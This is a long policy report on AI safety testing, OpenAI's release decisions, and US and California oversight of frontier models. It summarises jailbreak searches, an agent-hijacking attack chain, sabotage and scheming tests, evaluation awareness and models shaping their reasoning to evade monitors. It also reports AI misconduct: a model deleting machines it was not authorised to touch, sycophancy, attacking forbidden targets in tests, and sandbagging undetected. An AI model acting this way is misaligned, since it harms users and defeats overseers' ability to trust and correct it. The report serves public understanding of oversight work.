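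OpenAI worries especially about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many different prohibited requests. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for them automatically, or about 80 years of computing on one A100, a common data-centre chip. To see whether a jailbreak was useful to a hacker, OpenAI tried it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it never succeeded.

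The zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. The GPU hours measure how much searching the company did, but not what share of possible attacks it covered. Human testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, discovered universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

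OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocked everything would pass all these tests. In biology, Sol accepted 98.9% of harmless requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. In cybersecurity, OpenAI chose caution, with safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It expected them to block some legitimate users and let people retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

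### How the product treats ordinary users

The best way to test how a model handles everyday use is with realistic conversations. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the last answer from each, and had Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then checked whether the new answers broke OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI predicted from this that Sol would break the rules about as often as GPT-5.5 overall. It expected prohibited sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and prohibited responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. At 0.02%, a billion turns would include 200,000 such responses. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with that model's real record. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

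The simulation replaces only the final answer, so it can't show how a long conversation would have gone if the new model had been answering from the start. OpenAI partly addresses this with simulated users who hold long, difficult conversations about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September, also reports separate tests of six kinds of risk to users under 18. Because these tests are deliberately hard, they can show that one model does better than another, but not how often an ordinary user will get a bad answer.

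A product that acts for its users can also harm them by doing more than they asked. OpenAI simulated its own employees' programming work and found that Sol's actions were seriously objectionable more often than GPT-5.5's, though still rarely. In one case during internal use, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. The public uses the model differently, so OpenAI treats the simulation's rates mainly as a warning about its internal use.

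### What outside testers get and what they find

The US counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

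The US CAISI and the UK AISI both tested OpenAI's products in 2025 under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws looked harmless at first, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

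UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models without certain guardrails, internal policies and the monitoring system's written reasoning, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, it needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

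For GPT-5.6, UK AISI again saw the monitor's reasoning, along with the exact wording of the rules and live feedback on what the filters flagged. Four private red-teaming companies got similar access to the safeguards from 3 June and tested for more than a month. METR received the final model, its raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails.

| Evaluator | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
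| UK AISI | Cyberattacks | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 |
| UK AISI | Sabotage of AI safety research | No confirmed sabotage unless the testers had started it; then Sol continued it in about 1% of runs |
| Irregular, a security company | Unknown flaws in current products | Solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the hardest group |
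| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biology | Record scores on several expert tests; could substantially help some users, including laboratory experts with little computing experience |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | No evidence of a substantially higher risk than with earlier models |

The simulated company network was smaller and simpler than a real one, and nobody was actively defending it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the version without guardrails found a way round certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, but a criminal would find the method inconvenient in practice. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes no findings from CAISI.

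Most of these results reach the public through OpenAI's own summaries. METR published a separate report, but under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications teams to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

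Evaluators can also have financial ties to developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that when METR later investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

### Short access and tests the developer picks

Outside testers can run out of time before the developer has finished changing the product. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Testers are also short of staff. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may force it to measure some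 models late or skip them.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to work with testers continuously, which it considers more valuable than a single evaluation before each launch. The 2025 biology project supports that view. METR also wants deeper access. An outsider given a finished model for a few weeks cannot tell whether training has made it better behaved or only better at evading the company's monitoring. METR thinks nobody could check this without extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

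The developer also chooses most of the tests and pass marks. For two of its Critical tests in biology, OpenAI based the pass marks on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of its own specialists. For GPT-5.6, it replaced its old hacking puzzles and several self-improvement tests because models had mastered them or some questions were faulty. Those are good reasons, but changing the tests makes it harder for outsiders to compare successive models. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

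One proposed solution is a common standard for reporting tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with one such standard, called STREAM. Fuller reports would let other researchers spot a test that was too easy or a pass mark that was too high. But a developer could still leave out an awkward test, which is a reason to let someone else choose the tests.

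### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so testers check its chain of thought for signs that it has recognised the test. UK AISI found such signs from Sol in 3.2% of its ordinary sabotage tests and 9% of those where sabotage had already begun. Apollo found them in 16% of its samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

That fall could be good news, if Sol was less aware of the tests, or bad news, if it had become less likely to write the thought down. OpenAI also found that Sol could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, more often than GPT-5.5. At one typical length, Sol did so in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

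When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in capability tests without being detected. If a model did this without instructions, a low score would no longer be good evidence that it lacked a dangerous ability. Similarly, METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because the developer could see it, and would worry more about a future model that seemed to have stopped cheating.

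More realistic tests should help. OpenAI found almost no sign that Sol was thinking about being graded when it continued real conversations. Such reasoning was much more common in artificial tests with impossible programming tasks. Realism cannot solve the problem for weapons or major cyberattacks, because testers have few ordinary conversations to copy and cannot let the model carry out a real attack. For those risks, outside testers need the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also concluded from Astra that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

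### Updates after the test

A test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested. In August 2026, about a month after launching GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI put new versions of both into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore in use at once, and the July test results did not cover the one used for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

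OpenAI dealt with this by assessing the August versions again, publishing a new system card and labelling each version by month. It also promised to continue automated red-teaming for as long as the models are in use. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models after release, so the US government can check an update. Outsiders still cannot tell from these measures how large a change must be before the developer repeats the full set of tests. SB 53 lets each company set that threshold in its own framework.

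### California's plan for independent auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to make outside assessment more trustworthy. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations apply for the status, what qualifies them and when they can lose it.

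GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires applicants to describe the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough expertise and are free from control by the companies they assess. Applicants may accept a normal market fee from those companies, but not one that depends on the result. An agreement like METR's, which gave OpenAI a right of approval over the report, seems hard to reconcile with that independence, though the agency has yet to write the detailed criteria.

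The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers still have some reason to use it, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit, although the audit does not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and give the client a signed report, and they may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months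 after an audit. The legislature's summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking a job with the client during the audit.

The register may not cover most of the tests that developers now commission before a release. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls and processes a company needs in order to comply with state law. That definition would probably cover an audit of whether OpenAI had followed its framework under SB 53, but it might not cover a laboratory's test of how well a model could hack a browser.

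## Deciding inside the company whether to release

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. People inside the company use the test results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can reverse it.

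### Who can approve, delay or stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the roles of the advisory group and the leadership. The committee's powers also come from OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware.

| Who | Who they are | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints for one year at a time | Judge the model's capabilities and safeguards, and recommend what to do |
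| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Make the final decision to release, including accepting any remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the nonprofit's board | Review decisions, require more safeguards, halt a release |

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report must set out the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work. The group can recommend a release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

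The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members and can make decisions without it, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The group must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which encourages it to look for a small fix before recommending a long delay. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information.

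### What High and Critical ratings require

A High rating means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical rating means that it could create a new kind of threat.

A High rating brings different requirements depending on the danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. For AI self-improvement, a High rating requires only security controls.

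If a model is rated Critical, the requirements already apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it adopted a temporary rule to "halt further development" until it had. It said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. It gives examples of useful evidence, such as how long red-teamers need to find a jailbreak, but doesn't say what results would be good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

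### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI may also change its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust its own requirements only if it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
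- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

A sensible argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on ChatGPT may inconvenience honest users without preventing much harm. But the clause measures OpenAI's safeguards against those of its most careless competitor. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still have more. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the change would increase the overall risk.

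OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements of the GPT-6 Astra release. But competitors can also affect a decision less visibly, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it assesses a model's safeguards. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave this risk.

### What California and Delaware obtained

The Safety and Security Committee was operating before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a September 2024 resolution. The two attorneys general mostly made sure that the committee kept its powers once OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation ("the company").

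The agreement that OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed on 27 October contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
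- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
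- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Delaware secured very similar commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states named Zico Kolter, who already chaired the committee, as its first chair under the new structure.

OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, and send the state the contract containing the approval right. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

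These notices cover the structure that governs releases, but the California agreement does not require OpenAI to tell the state that a release is coming or that the committee has objected to one. A San Francisco court decides disputes about the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's own board can give up.

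Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The nonprofit also owns about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), so it would lose money if delaying a release hurt the company.

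Kolter later gave some evidence against Weissman's view when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and accepts that it is encouraging. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

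### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt wrong

Most changes to a chatbot fall well below the High and Critical thresholds. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. People posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

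OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Before the launch, it had tested the update on mathematics, programming and general conversation, and had checked for dangerous answers. It had also given the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Both sets of results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

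Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval was a poor test of the update because it was part of the cause of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People often prefer agreeable answers, so a trial that asked whether they liked the update was likely to reward the same fault.

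OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even without numerical proof. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, but the framework would probably not have stopped the update because it covers only catastrophic harm. OpenAI deals with persuasion and users' emotional well-being through other policies. A product with hundreds of millions of users can therefore do widespread harm without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

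### How OpenAI came to release GPT-6 Astra

Astra tested the framework much more directly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

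OpenAI had already slowed model development after the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra was not involved. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

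OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

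Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on what "halt further development" means. It stopped some of the work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI can argue that it specified the new safeguards in August, before it had confirmed the rating, and that the rule does not say where it must write them down. But it had not updated the framework by the start of September, though it had expected to do so before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". The complaint is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's process than as evidence that it broke the rule. Without a standard written in advance, people outside OpenAI had nothing to check Astra against.

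OpenAI had to show that the safeguards would stop criminals from misusing Astra and stop Astra from taking harmful actions without permission. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at launch and planned to give more defenders access later.

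To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets they were not supposed to attack. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

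That caution matters because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. If the tests had made Astra's behaviour look better than it was, the monitors would have to catch the problem with less evidence than before.

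In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI explained why it considered the release acceptable but did not say who approved it. It did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee in either announcement.

### How Anthropic divides the decision

Other developers have also made rules for when to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such rules among the features that developers' safety policies share, along with some form of internal and external oversight.

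Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to go ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the company's directors. The policy did not give the trust a veto over individual models.

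OpenAI's committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can stop a release itself. The trustees are further from the decision but have less to gain from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the grade covers much more than release decisions. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause shows that its different structure does not remove the pressure from competitors.

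### Can the committee resist commercial pressure?

OpenAI has shown that it will accept some delay. The August pauses held up its research, and the monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to training or customers. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can slow a release without conflict. But there is no public example of the committee permanently blocking a model, or of the chief executive wanting to release one and being overruled.

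The committee also depends on the company for information. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

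In early September, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board. Two directors who had joined both boards that summer run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A more independent director, Paul Christiano, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

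A committee with few staff needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who afterwards wrote to the committee and the advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had followed the company's working norms and warn that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing them, that fear could keep employees from reporting problems to the committee.

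### What an outsider can check

Some of OpenAI's promises are easy to check. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a major model, although it may leave out sensitive details. Anyone can compare those reasons with the rules for the model's rating. They can also check whether a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board, and whether the company has published the annual progress report that its agreement with California requires.

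The decision itself is much harder to examine. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows how broadly it defines "safety and security". Outsiders also cannot tell whether the advisory group supported a release or the leadership overruled it. OpenAI could disclose both facts, along with the date of the committee's review, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

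In November 2026 OpenAI started letting some outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They may be able to tell whether the evidence behind a release is sound, but they wouldn't necessarily know how OpenAI's leaders used it. The California attorney general has better access to that information than the public, because the office has a right to the approval contract and to quarterly meetings with senior staff. The attorney general could ask at one of those meetings whether the committee approved Astra, but neither side has to publish the answer.

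## Government review before release

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, but since June 2026 the US government has influenced when some models reach the public. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show officials their most capable models up to 30 days early. The order bars its use to create compulsory licensing. But within four weeks the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had agreed to hold GPT-5.6 back from the public at the government's request.

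### Testing agreements before the order

The US government first got early access to models in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within NIST, test their major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the testing continued.

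Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI in spring 2026. Microsoft made a parallel agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute on the same day it signed with CAISI. The newsletter Superintelligence describes the British agreement as deliberately broader.

CAISI's agreements gave it access to models but no power to delay their release. For example, it found the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released the product. The arrangement suited developers, who got free expert testing and kept control of the launch date.

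### How the White House came to want more

Trump started his second term promising to free AI from government constraints. By early May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws so quickly that the company withheld it from general use in April.

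Some officials publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then abruptly cancelled it. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

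The order he signed days later was nearly identical to the draft. The biggest known change shortened the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Ninety days would have been a long wait for companies that now update their models every month or two.

### From a model in development to a "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for using them. The process has four steps:

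1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether the model's cyber capabilities are above a set threshold.
3. If they are, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
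4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Several agencies share the work.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Create the classified tests and the framework | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through NIST |
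| Decide which models are covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War |

CAISI, which had already tested dozens of models, is part of NIST and so has only an advisory role in the new system. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the choice of an intelligence agency significant. A civilian regulator would normally publish a proposed standard and take comments, whereas developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the NSA's standard. Foreign companies may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

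The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before it goes to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have the model to themselves. It also doesn't specify what should happen if officials think a model is too dangerous. It gives them no power to refuse a release and sets no deadline for them to say they are satisfied.

The order's tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the definition, although OpenAI ranks the two dangers equally in its framework.

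Section 3(c) of the order prevents anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot base a licensing system on that section, but another clause expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 50 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

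Even so, President Trump's order asked for more than President Biden's 2023 order, because it asked developers to hand over the models themselves, though only voluntarily. Biden's order required developers to provide information. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that it did not encourage them to hand over their models.

### The unpublished framework

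Officials finished the framework in early August 2026 and decided not to publish it. The order classified the tests, and the threshold is also classified, but the order did not classify the framework. A White House official defended the decision, telling Axios that the administration had no plans to "broadcast" material widely merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

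On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with selected companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer does not let the public download it, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
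- Open models are outside the framework, and it disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment. Fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single office is responsible.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, because they apply only to the version tested. But it leaves little time to fix a serious problem, and the developer may already have customers waiting. The limit on employees could also hinder AI companies, because they use their newest models in their own research and programming.

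Exempting open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can switch the model off or add a filter, but a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A check before release would therefore arguably matter more for open models. One practical reason for the exemption is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA.

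A coalition from the left and right asked for the secret framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan argues that the secrecy benefits large companies because they have read the rules and their smaller competitors have not. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A startup could work on a model for months without knowing whether the government expected to see it.

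A compromise published in Tech Policy Press would keep the detailed tests classified but have the government publish a simpler first screen based on computing power or capability. Developers above the threshold would know to expect a review. California already has a public threshold of this kind, at 10^26 operations. A screen based on computing power could miss a dangerous model that needed little of it to train, but the government could still use the classified tests to catch it.

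The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK because its AI Security Institute has been testing OpenAI's models before release.

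### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department required export licences for both models. Anthropic's customers lost access, and Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

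The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce the power to require export licences. Congress wrote the act to keep sensitive goods, software and know-how from foreign countries and their citizens. Americans probably lost Fable 5 too because the rules also treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, and chatbot companies do not usually check their customers' citizenship. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, which makes an export rule a much stronger deterrent than the $1 million fine in California's SB 53.

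The use of this law on a chatbot raises several legal doubts.

It is uncertain whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce has previously advised that a company does not normally export software by letting foreign customers run it on the company's own servers, because the customers never receive a copy. Fable 5's users received its answers but not its weights. The government could argue that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are controlled technology, but that would be a reason to control those answers rather than the whole service.

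Free speech is another difficulty. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is weak authority. Model weights may also have less protection than source code, since nobody writes or reads them to communicate ideas.

Even a company with a good argument would struggle to challenge an export decision in court, because the 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the law that lets courts overturn arbitrary actions by federal agencies. Anthropic could have raised constitutional objections, but 18 days is too short for the courts to settle such questions. The withdrawal left them open, and Commerce can try the same thing again.

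There is a reasonable case for the government's action. Congress gave the Commerce Department wide powers over emerging technology that matters to national security, and a model that can find flaws in critical software seems to qualify. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticizes the policy, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

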